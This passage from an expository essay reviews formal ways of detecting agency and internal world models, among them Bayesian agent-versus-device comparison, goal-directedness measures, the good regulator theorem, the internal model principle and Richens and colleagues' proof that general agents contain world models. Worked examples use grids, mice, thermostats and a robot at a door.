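Running in circles and following walls are clearly classified as device behaviour. (For wall-following, the published posterior implies a difference of 17.24 instead of 25.46, but the odds are overwhelming either way.) The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the wall-follower's path without assuming that it wants to avoid walls. The direct route to the magenta balloon favours agency by about 940 to 1. The roundabout route to the blue balloon favours it by nearly 100,000 to 1, even though it takes almost twice as many steps as necessary. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up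 for the detours.

The odds that the triangle is an agent depend heavily on which descriptions the observer allows. For the trajectory with a change of target, they are about 700 trillion to one in favour of agency if the agent may switch goals, with a probability of switching that falls as the trajectory goes on. The same moves give odds of about a trillion to one against agency if the agent must keep the same goal throughout.

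For the random trajectory, the calculation gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. But giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 at every step would score $100 \ln 4 = 138.6$, which is better than either description. The observer assumed that the triangle is one or the other, so the 0.92 only means that the device description fits slightly less badly than the agent description.

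### How much the priors decide

The four goals and 24 contexts suit this grid, but an observer of an unfamiliar system needs a broader set of descriptions. The most general set includes every computable device and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, following Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference. But a planner is also a program, so any agent can be rewritten as a device that contains a planner and a goal. This adds at most $c$ bits, where $c$ is the length of the planner, so the odds in favour of agency can never exceed $2^c$, however long the trajectory. The constant $c$ depends on the programming language, and it would be tiny in a language with a built-in planner.

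Orseau and colleagues suggest the speed prior, which also penalises computation time, as a partial remedy. Planning is slow, so a device that contains a planner is penalised heavily. But the agent description is not penalised for the time its planning takes, and they note that everything may then look like an agent. They propose doubling the penalty on the length of goals to compensate. This may work, but the observer is then adjusting the penalties until the results look right.

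The specification theorem raises a related problem, since it shows that every deterministic device can be described as a perfect agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* says that Orseau and colleagues assume well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, and questions whether anyone can in principle tell the two apart in this way.

Orseau and colleagues can reply that they never denied that every system has both descriptions. A goal such as "do exactly what this device does" has to contain the device's program, so it is no shorter than the device description and a complexity prior gives it no advantage. In the grid, it has no weight because only the four balloons count as goals. I find nothing wrong with this reply, but it makes the whole result depend on the prior over goals.

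The comparison also works less well if the observer allows every computable goal. The goal "do what this device does" takes a program only slightly longer than the device's own, so the odds against agency for a deterministic device can grow only slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The odds against the circling triangle being an agent are overwhelming only if the observer has ruled out such goals in advance.

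McGregor and colleagues stress that mechanisms and goals are two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, not competing hypotheses. In the calculation, however, the two probabilities must add up to one. A probability of 0.97 for agency is better read as a measure of how much the observer gains by talking about goals. It does not leave a 3 percent chance that the system is a mere mechanism, because every physical system has a mechanism.

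### Whether the system would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

They make two objections to the approach based on description length. The first is that very simple behaviour leaves nothing to compress. The grid formulas support this: if each balloon has a single best first move and the triangle's move suits just one balloon, $M_g$ and $M_d$ both equal 1/4, and the probability of agency stays at 0.5. The second is that the approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake accidental success for agency. The sliding puck is a better example of this than the rock, because the rock has a very short device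 description ("it stays where it is").

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their criterion with a mouse on the middle of three squares. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. Going right brings cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and going left with probability 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left if an experimenter changes the cheese's usual location to the left and the mouse has enough trials to find out. It will also switch if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips to the side it didn't choose.

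A further test separates the mouse's goal from its means. The experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up and then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies decisions and goals if agents respond optimally to every change. Real animals would do so only approximately.

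The criterion gives different answers from description length. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not. By this standard, AlphaGo's policy network would probably not count as an agent once its training had ended, although "it wants to win at Go" is still by far the shortest description of its play.

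Adaptation is stronger evidence than a single trajectory, but a system can adapt with very little knowledge of the world. A mouse could keep just two running averages, one of how often going left has led to cheese and one for going right, and choose the direction with the higher average. After enough trials, it would pass the tests with the cheese and the ice. Its averages would predict how often each move succeeds, but they wouldn't separate the effect of the ice from the location of the cheese. A success rate of 0.7 for going right could mean that moves on the ice work 75 percent of the time and the cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, or that the two percentages are swapped.

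### Doing better than chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) return to prediction but compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a set of devices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

To calculate it, she needs to know what behaviour a goal predicts. A perfectly rational system would always choose the best action, but real systems have different levels of competence. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids any further assumptions. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, this policy is

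$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

where $U$ is the utility and $\beta$ is the level of competence. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the policy approaches the optimal one. The observer picks the $\beta$ that predicts the system best and subtracts the score of a uniform guess.

In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1. The best prediction also gives 80 percent to the cheese, which corresponds to $\beta = \ln 2$. The goal-directedness is

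$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. One that always avoids it scores the same, because the goal predicts its behaviour equally well with a negative $\beta$. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score.

Multiplying the utility by a constant does not change the result, and a system scores zero for any outcome that it cannot affect. But if the observer may attach utility to the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as in the specification theorem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by attaching utility only to outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. The restriction is sensible, but the observer must still decide which outcomes to consider.

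MacDermott and colleagues found that a policy's goal-directedness score can depend on whether it is measured against the true goal or against the best-fitting goal found by search. In their experiments, an agent has to reach a target in a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge, while wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. Goal-directedness fell towards zero as the share of random moves in the policy rose. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and measured the optimal policy for each version. The score for the true goal fell, because more policies do well at an easier task, which makes success weaker evidence of trying. But the best score across possible goals stayed high. The optimal policy headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true goal did.

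Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, press this difficulty by asking whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether a tennis player wants to win or to win by a margin. In the grid with the cliff, the measure scores the narrower goal higher even though the wider one is correct. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness indicates how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure.

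Their example of a mouse in a grid without cheese is less convincing. Without cheese, all strategies are equally good, so the measure gives zero, and they object that wandering becomes indistinguishable from looking for cheese. Zero seems right, because nothing the mouse does could provide evidence either way. MacDermott and colleagues interpret their score as evidence and warn that a low score does not show that a system has no goal.

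The measure also applies only to the situations that the system encounters, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment. Because the measure compares the system with random choice, a simple thermostat gets the maximum score as long as its output is always the single best option. Orseau and colleagues at least include the thermostat's reactive rule as a competing description.

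### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency requires such choices. They start from a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. In their view, an observer checking any of these conditions must first make a choice that the system itself does not determine.

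Whether the boundary of a person holding a stick includes the stick depends on what she is doing with it. The observer's choice of causal variables determines whether a system counts as the source of its actions, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. An observer could say that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means responding differently to the same input.

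Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. The triangle that changes its target illustrates their claim well, because one assumption about switching goals reverses enormous odds. Even if agency depends on a frame of reference, it need not be a matter of taste. A car's speed depends on a frame too, and everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. But physicists can convert a speed between frames, while Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency and leave open how to choose a frame. Until someone supplies a principle for choosing, it would help to check whether a verdict holds under several reasonable frames.

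### Why a high score need not reveal a model

Even if all reasonable observers agreed that a system is best described as an agent, this would not show that it contains a model of its surroundings, because the observer supplies the model. An observer can predict the walker's route from her destination only with a map of the city. Orseau and colleagues use the true layout of the grid to work out the best moves to each balloon. A high probability of agency means that this layout and a goal help them predict the triangle's moves, whether or not anything inside the triangle represents the layout.

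The triangle has no map, since an experimenter chooses its moves. A machine that replayed the moves that took the triangle to the magenta balloon would produce the same trajectory and get the same score, as would a table that listed the right move for every cell. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same limitation, because it depends only on the policy and the environment. They suggest that looking at a system's internal mechanisms could have advantages.

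Success at a difficult task needs an explanation, but that explanation may lie in the system's history. Someone who solved the grid could have written the table, and the tiger counter has a similar origin. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

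## Whether successful regulation implies a model

If no system could succeed without a model, success would be evidence of one, whatever the system's history. The best-known claim of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It is the title of a paper by Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They concluded that the brain must model its environment because it regulates its owner's survival. Their proof establishes much less, and later researchers have tried to repair it by adding assumptions or by changing what counts as a model.

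### What Conant and Ashby proved

One of their examples of regulation is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light vary from shot to shot. The hunter's brain is the regulator, the bird and the gun belong to the rest of the system, and a good outcome is a hit. Conant and Ashby first call a regulator good if it secures a good outcome against every disturbance. For the proof, however, they switch to another criterion, the entropy of the outcome:

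$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z)$$

The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulator minimizes this entropy. By this standard, a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would be an excellent regulator, an example Harwood (2024) repeats in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

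In the proof, a system event $s$ occurs with a fixed probability, the regulator responds to it with an action $r$, and the two together determine the outcome $z$. Harwood gives an example with three of each:

| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
| $r_2$ | $z_3$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
| $r_3$ | $z_2$ | $z_1$ | $z_1$ |

Suppose the three events are equally likely. The regulator responds to $s_2$ with $r_2$ and to $s_3$ with $r_3$, but when $s_1$ occurs it picks $r_1$ or $r_2$ with equal probability. The outcome is $z_1$ five times in six and $z_3$ otherwise, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always responds to $s_1$ with $r_1$, the outcome is always $z_1$ and the entropy falls to zero.

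In general, if a regulator responds to the same event with actions that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. So all the actions an optimal regulator uses in response to one event must lead to the same outcome. It may still choose among them at random, as it could between $r_2$ and $r_3$ in the table, which both turn $s_2$ into $z_1$. Conant and Ashby regard such randomness as unnecessary complexity. Without it, each event leads to exactly one action, so there is a function $h$ with $r = h(s)$. They call the regulator a model of the system because $h$ maps the system's events to the regulator's actions.

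Conant and Ashby admit that more complex regulators may do equally well without being models, so they have not shown that every good regulator is a model. The mathematician John Baez noted this gap in a 2016 blog post, as did Wentworth (2021) in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*.

Even the simplest regulators are models only in a very weak sense. The function $h$ may give the same action for every event. If $r_3$ led to $z_1$ in every column of the table, a regulator that always chose $r_3$ would be optimal, and Harwood sees no sense in calling it a model. Wentworth objects that the regulator in the proof observes the system's event directly, so it has nothing to infer. A regulator that just copied its input to its output could count as a model. Another blog post, *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022), calls the theorem correct but trivial.

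It is also unclear whether the theorem applies to ordinary thermostats. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to errors from those that respond to the causes of errors. A cow has both, since a centre in its brain generates heat when its blood cools, and nerves in its skin detect cold air and trigger a response before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby consider error correction inferior because an error must occur first, but they say that the theorem covers it. A reader of a later post by Harwood disagreed, arguing that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything. The reader also objected that the theorem leaves out time and gives the regulator no access to the outcome. Harwood replied that the setup is a toy model.

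### A version that requires memory

Wentworth's first repair to the theorem gives the regulator only evidence about the system's state and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior (the same probabilities for the system's state), they pose the same decision problem. A regulator without unnecessary variation therefore responds to both in the same way, so its action is a function of the posterior. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2025) proves a matching result for regulators that minimise entropy. Harwood points out that such theorems concern only inputs and outputs. The regulator behaves as if it calculates a posterior, but it need not calculate anything.

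Wentworth's main result does concern what happens inside. The regulator receives some early evidence, keeps part of it in memory, and gets a further message before it acts. The result has four conditions:

- The regulator acts optimally, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
- It must carry the early evidence in memory until it acts.
- Memory is costly, so it stores as little as optimal action allows.
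- The later message can set many different tasks. For any two posteriors that the early evidence might produce, at least one message makes the best responses different.

Under these conditions, the contents of memory correspond one to one with the posterior. If two posteriors differ, some later message calls for different responses, and a regulator with the same memory in both cases would respond in the same way and get at least one of them wrong. Different posteriors therefore require different memories. If two pieces of evidence produce the same posterior, on the other hand, the best responses are the same for every task, and storing the difference would waste memory. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that only one way of responding is optimal.)

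A variation on the tiger problem shows how the range of tasks matters. An agent hears three sounds, each 85 percent reliable as before. It then learns the penalty for meeting the tiger and can either open a door, for a possible reward of 10, or walk away with nothing. The eight possible sequences of sounds produce only four posteriors, because the posterior depends on which side leads and by how much, not on the order of the sounds. The lead is either one or three, and a lead of three makes the agent 99.5 percent sure where the tiger is.

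If the penalty is always 100, the agent should walk away when the lead is only one, so it needs three memory states, one for each door and one for walking away. If the penalty is sometimes 10, opening a door at a lead of one is worth 7 on average, so the agent has to remember which side was ahead. It then needs four memory states, one for each posterior.

This is a much better argument for an internal model than the original theorem, but the model is still limited. The four memory states could be positions of a lever, with a fixed table that gives the best response to each position and penalty. The agent uses the information the lever carries about where the tiger is. But like the tiger counter, the lever holds no information about how reliable the sounds are or what opening a door does. The conditions are also hard to meet. The result doesn't apply to a thermostat with a fixed setting, because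 it has only one task, and few animals are likely to be exactly optimal or to store the bare minimum.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published for linear systems in 1976. Suppose a heated room is at exactly the right temperature but loses heat at a steady rate. The heater must keep replacing that heat even though the error is zero. If its output depended only on the current error, it would always supply the same heat at zero error, so it could hold the exact temperature for only one rate of loss. To hold it at any steady rate of loss, the controller needs an internal quantity that settles at the right value. If the loss rises and falls over 24 hours, the controller has to generate a 24-hour cycle itself. In both cases, something inside the controller behaves like the source of the disturbance.

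Baltieri and colleagues restate a more abstract version by Hepburn and Wonham, which divides the world into an environment, a plant and a controller. The environment produces disturbances and nothing affects it. The plant is the thing to be controlled, such as the room, and the controller can observe its full state. Three further assumptions are needed:

- From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
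- Once it is there, the controller's state changes no longer depend on the plant.
- Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

It follows that the controller models the environment. There is a map $\mu$ from environment states to controller states that respects how both change:

$$\mu(\text{next environment state}) = \text{next controller state after } \mu(\text{environment state})$$

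A 12-hour clock is a model of a 24-hour day in this sense. The map takes both 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. to 3. An hour later, the clock has moved to 4, and the map takes both 4 a.m. and 4 p.m. to 4.

Baltieri and colleagues connect this kind of model to beliefs by interpreting each model state as the set of world states that map to it. When the clock shows 3, an observer can say it believes that the time is either 3 a.m. or 3 p.m. They prove that beliefs obtained this way always change consistently, as required of an interpretation map that assigns sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. But these beliefs are very restricted, because no two of them overlap and observations have no effect on them, just as daylight has no effect on a clock.

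They also question the assumptions. They find the last one hard to motivate, and without it they can show only that the controller models the whole system, including itself. The assumption that the controller stops responding to the plant is also strong. In a noisy environment, a controller that corrects errors and has some margin around its target must keep responding even within that margin. A thermostat that keeps switching the boiler on and off to stay between two temperatures also violates this assumption. The principle therefore gives good reason to expect an internal model in controllers that cancel a predictable disturbance exactly, but it does not cover regulation in general.

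### Regulators without an obvious model

Researchers in artificial life, who build simple lifelike systems in simulation or hardware, have many examples of successful behaviour with no obvious model behind it. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary carts with two light sensors wired to two wheels. In one design, each sensor slows the wheel on its own side. A lamp to the left slows the left wheel more, so the cart turns towards the lamp, slows as it approaches and stops nearby. The cart is controlled by little more than two wires, though someone watching might say that it likes the light.

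Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, used simulated evolution to produce small neural networks that steer an agent towards falling circles and away from falling diamonds. In 2003, he analysed how one of these agents told the shapes apart. His explanation treats the network, the body and the falling object as a single dynamical system, in which the agent's movements and sensory input affect each other. This explanation doesn't require the agent to store a description of circles and diamonds.

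The best-known philosophical case is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine's speed steady. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms that carry heavy balls. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open the valve. In a 1995 paper, the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared this with a hypothetical governor that measures the speed, calculates its difference from the target, and works out a valve setting. The real governor takes none of these steps, and van Gelder proposed that cognition might be more like the real governor than the computing one.

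An obvious reply is that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. For arms of length $l$ on a spindle turning at $\omega$ radians per second, the angle $\theta$ from the vertical settles where

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,\omega^2}$$

with $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. With arms 50 centimetres long, this gives about 44 degrees at 50 revolutions per minute and 60 degrees at 60. But van Gelder pointed out that angle and speed match in this way only at equilibrium. If the load suddenly drops, the spindle may reach 60 revolutions per minute while the arms are still near 44 degrees. Each quantity is continually changing the other, and he thought that "representation" was too simple a word for this relationship.

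The philosopher William Bechtel argued in 1998 that the governor's arms stand in for the engine's speed, because the valve responds to the arms, whose purpose is to make it respond to the speed. This seems right, but it shows only that the governor carries information about the current speed. A world model must contain information from which someone could predict what closing the valve will do, and Bechtel's argument does not show that the governor contains this.

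The governor also doesn't contradict the internal model principle, because it doesn't hold the speed exactly constant. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. This requires the arms to hang lower, which they do only if the engine runs more slowly. The governor lacks the internal quantity that would remove this error.

### A theorem for all good regulators

In their 2025 paper on embodied agents, Virgo and colleagues name Braitenberg's and Beer's work as apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's claim. They respond by assuming very little about the regulator and accepting a weaker kind of model, one that an observer attributes to the regulator. The beliefs are sets of possible states without probabilities, as with the clock.

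The system is a deterministic Moore machine, with output $\omega(y)$ and next state $f(y,s)$ as before. The environment is also deterministic. Given action $a$ in state $h$, it moves to state $h'$ and produces sensor value $s$, written $e(h,a) = (h',s)$. One step therefore takes the system and environment from $(y,h)$ to $(f(y,s),h')$, where $(h',s) = e(h,\omega(y))$.

The observer chooses a good set $G$ of the pairs she counts as success. For a thermostat, these might be all the pairs in which the room is between 19 and 22 degrees. For an animal regulating its body temperature, $G$ would restrict the animal's internal state instead. The system is a good regulator if $G$ contains a regulating set $R$, which is a non-empty, forward-closed set of pairs. Forward-closed means that a step from any pair in $R$ leads to a pair in $R$. This requirement is weaker than in the internal model principle,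 because the system has to succeed only from some starting points and need not recover from a disturbance.

The regulating set provides the beliefs:

$$\psi(y) = \{h : (y,h) \in R\}$$

When the system is in state $y$, the observer says the system believes that the environment is in one of the states that occur with $y$ in $R$.

These beliefs have to change in a reasonable way. Suppose someone knows that the environment is in some set $B$ of states, takes action $a$ and receives sensor value $s$. She can conclude that the new state is in the set

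$$\text{update}(B,a,s) = \{h' : e(h,a) = (h',s) \text{ for some } h \in B\}.$$

Virgo and colleagues call the attributed beliefs consistent if, for every $y$ and $s$,

$$\text{update}(\psi(y),\omega(y),s) \subseteq \psi(f(y,s)).$$

The new belief must include every state that the evidence leaves open. It may also include others, so the system is allowed to forget.

The proof follows mostly from these definitions. $R$ is forward-closed exactly when, for every pair $(y,h)$ in $R$, the next pair $(f(y,s),h')$ is also in $R$. By the definition of $\psi$, this means that whenever $h$ is in $\psi(y)$, the resulting $h'$ is in $\psi(f(y,s))$. For a given sensor value $s$, these resulting states $h'$ are exactly the members of $\text{update}(\psi(y),\omega(y),s)$. So $R$ is forward-closed if and only if the beliefs are consistent.

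Similarly, let $\phi(y) = \{h : (y,h) \in G\}$ be the environment states that count as good when the system is in state $y$. Then $R$ lies inside $G$ if and only if $\psi(y) \subseteq \phi(y)$ for every $y$, which means that every environment state consistent with the system's belief is good. $R$ is non-empty if and only if at least one internal state has a non-empty belief. A system is therefore a good regulator exactly when an observer can use some set $R$ to interpret it as having consistent beliefs about its environment, including that it is succeeding and will continue to succeed.

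The theorem does not require the regulator to be simple or to observe the whole environment. It also applies to systems that regulate only themselves. An animal that keeps its own temperature within limits can be read as having beliefs about its surroundings, even though the good set places no conditions on them. Virgo and colleagues prove the result only for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and they say that how to extend it to noisy systems is not obvious.

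### What a thermostat believes about the temperature

The following example is not from Virgo and colleagues. A thermostat is either on or off. The room warms by 1 degree per step when the thermostat is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat reads the new temperature and switches on at 20 degrees or less and off at 21 or more. The good set contains every pair of thermostat state and room temperature in which the temperature is from 19 to 22 degrees.

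| Current pair | New temperature | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| on, 19 | 20 | on, 20 |
| on, 20 | 21 | off, 21 |
| off, 21 | 20 | on, 20 |
| off, 22 | 21 | off, 21 |

Each next pair is also one of the four current pairs, so the set is forward-closed. Under this interpretation, "on" means that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" means that it is at 21 or 22. If the thermostat is on and the next reading is 20, a person with the same beliefs could conclude that the room is at exactly 20 degrees. The thermostat stays on, which still means 19 or 20, so its state doesn't keep all the information in the reading.

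The two pairs (on, 20) and (off, 21) also form a regulating set, since each leads to the other. With this set, the observer interprets the same device as certain of the temperature at every step. The largest regulating set has six pairs, because it adds (on, 21) and (off, 20), and "on" then means 19, 20 or 21 degrees. The observer can choose any of the three sets without changing the thermostat, the room or the task. The sets differ only in the starting points she considers. Once the room has settled, it alternates between 20 and 21 degrees, which is a reason to prefer the smallest set. However, someone interested in how the thermostat responds to other starting temperatures would need a larger one.

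An observer who interprets a thermostat as solving a POMDP may attribute to it the belief that boilers cool rooms. The theorem instead provides an interpretation in which the attributed model is the actual room, where heating raises the temperature. But Virgo and colleagues say only that this interpretation is available. A different one with a simpler model might be more useful.

If the theorem could be extended to continuous time, one could treat the Watt governor the same way. Its internal state would be the angle and velocity of its arms, and its belief would be the set of engine speeds and loads that can accompany them. Van Gelder observed that one arm angle can occur with several engine speeds. This would make the governor's beliefs less precise, but it would still have beliefs in this sense. The argument defends only a very minimal notion of belief, and van Gelder could reasonably reply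 that it adds nothing to the equations.

### The doorstop

Virgo and colleagues acknowledge how little their notion of a model requires, using the example of a doorstop. A doorstop has one internal state, one output and one possible input, and it works by staying where it is. The theorem applies to it whenever there is a regulating set in which the door stays open. Since the doorstop has only one state, its belief is always that whole set. The belief never changes, though it could be enormously complicated, covering every combination of draughts and passers-by that leaves the door open.

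Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects until one remains. The detective's beliefs change with each clue, and solving the case depends on those changes. Braitenberg's carts and Beer's agents lie somewhere in between, since they respond to their surroundings but their success also depends partly on their bodies and environment. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice to begin designing a regulator by building a model, which is unnecessary when, for example, a wedge is enough to keep a door open.

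They leave open how to measure whether an attributed model is trivial. One simple measure would be how much an observer can learn about the environment from the system's state. An observer of the doorstop learns only that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set. With the four pairs in the table, learning that the thermostat is on reduces four possible temperatures to two, which is one bit of information. With the six-pair set, it rules out only one of the four temperatures, which is about 0.4 bits. The result depends on the regulating set, so the measure would need a rule for choosing one. The rule could be to always take the largest, although Virgo and colleagues note that it may be hard to identify.

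Information alone would still be a poor measure. If someone glued a thermometer to the doorstop and counted its reading as part of the doorstop's state, an observer could read changing beliefs about the temperature from that state. But the door would stay open even if the thermometer got stuck, whereas a thermostat stuck in the "on" state would soon make the room too hot. A measure of non-triviality would have to count only the differences between internal states that success depends on. It should also rank the detective above the thermostat, whose state depends only on the latest reading, so it would have to consider how much a system's success depends on combining evidence from different times.

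## What a policy across many goals reveals

Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem varies the regulator's task, but the memory it requires need not record what actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at enough goals that take several steps, an analyst who knows its policy can calculate the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that an action taken in one state leads to another.

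Richens and colleagues present this as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representations. Engineers have since built many capable agents by "model-free" training, which gives them no explicit model of their environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that such agents must still learn an implicit model if they become general enough.

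### Competence at many goals

The environment in the theorem is simpler than a POMDP, because the agent sees the state and there is no fixed reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. Many real environments violate this last condition because some changes, such as breaking a vase, can't be undone.

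The experimenter gives the agent a goal in a small formal language instead of a reward. The simplest goals require some state or action to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. The experimenter can put these in a fixed order ("eventually be in the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher") and can also offer alternatives, any of which counts as success. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

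The agent's policy gives an action for every history and every goal, and it involves no randomness. For each goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent must satisfy

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{success} \mid \pi)$$

where $\delta$ is the failure rate. If the best possible policy achieves some goal half the time and $\delta$ is 0.2, the agent must achieve it at least 40 percent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was trained or how it works inside.

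### Finding where the choice flips

Suppose a cleaning robot stands in a hall in front of a sticking door, and each push gets it into the kitchen with probability $p = 0.7$. An analyst who does not know $p$ gives the robot a goal that involves pushing the door 100 times, returning to the hall after each try. The goal has two alternatives, getting through at most $k$ times or getting through more than $k$ times. The robot's first move must show which one it has chosen, for example by flashing a light for the first or beeping for the second.

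The robot can always get back to the hall, so its best chance of success under each alternative depends only on $p$ and follows from the binomial distribution:

| $k$ | At most $k$ | More than $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 68 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 69 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 70 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 71 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 72 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

An optimal robot beeps for every $k$ up to 69 and flashes its light from 70 onwards. The analyst subtracts 0.5 from the flip point of 70 and divides by 100 to estimate $p$ as 0.695. She needs only the robot's first move after each question, so she never has to watch it push the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives her the whole transition function.

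The robot need not be very good for the estimate to be close. If its failure rate is 0.5, it may choose the worse alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. The first flash can then come anywhere from $k = 68$ to $k = 72$, which still puts the estimate between 0.675 and 0.715. The range is narrow because the chances of success change quickly around $k = 70$.

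Richens and colleagues prove a general guarantee for the estimate $\hat p$:

$$|\hat p - p| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each try adds two subgoals (pushing the door in the hall, and the outcome) and the signal adds one, so 100 tries make a goal of depth 201. The error is then guaranteed to be at most 0.046 for an optimal robot and 0.065 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. When the failure rate $\delta$ is small and the depth $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ plus $1/n$.

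The estimate is least informative about rare events. If the robot damages the door once in a thousand pushes, the analyst can ask about damage instead of getting through. An optimal robot will then prefer "at most 0 times" in 100 tries, but it would do so for any probability of damage below about 0.7 percent. An agent that is competent only up to a limited depth therefore need not know how rare such an event is.

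### Goals that end after one step

Richens and colleagues also consider agents that pursue only goals that must be met immediately after their first action. Suppose the robot has to be in the kitchen at the next step, and it pushes the door instead of the wall. This shows that the door is at least as good a choice as the wall, but not how good either is. The two might be equally likely to work, in which case any choice is optimal and $p$ could have any value from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues use this possibility to prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind puts no limits on any single transition probability.

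The sticking door avoids the problem because both alternatives involve the same action. The robot compares pushing and getting through with pushing and not getting through, and it can do this only if an earlier move signals its choice. A thermostat with a dial accepts many goals, but if each goal is only to bring the next reading closer to the setting, its policy can show at most that heating works no worse than not heating.

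An agent with one long-term goal also reveals little, at least if it reacts only to the current state. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are $5^{20}$ such deterministic policies, so learning which one the agent follows provides at most about 46 bits. That is far too little to specify the environment's 100 state-action pairs, each of which has its own distribution over outcomes.

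### Experiments with simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in random environments of this size, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on random sequences of 500 to 10,000 steps, ten agents for each length, and then extracted transition probabilities using goals of increasing depth. The table gives some of the mean errors.

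| Maximum depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's standard of competence for any $\delta$ below 1. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, since real agents will also do poorly at some goals.

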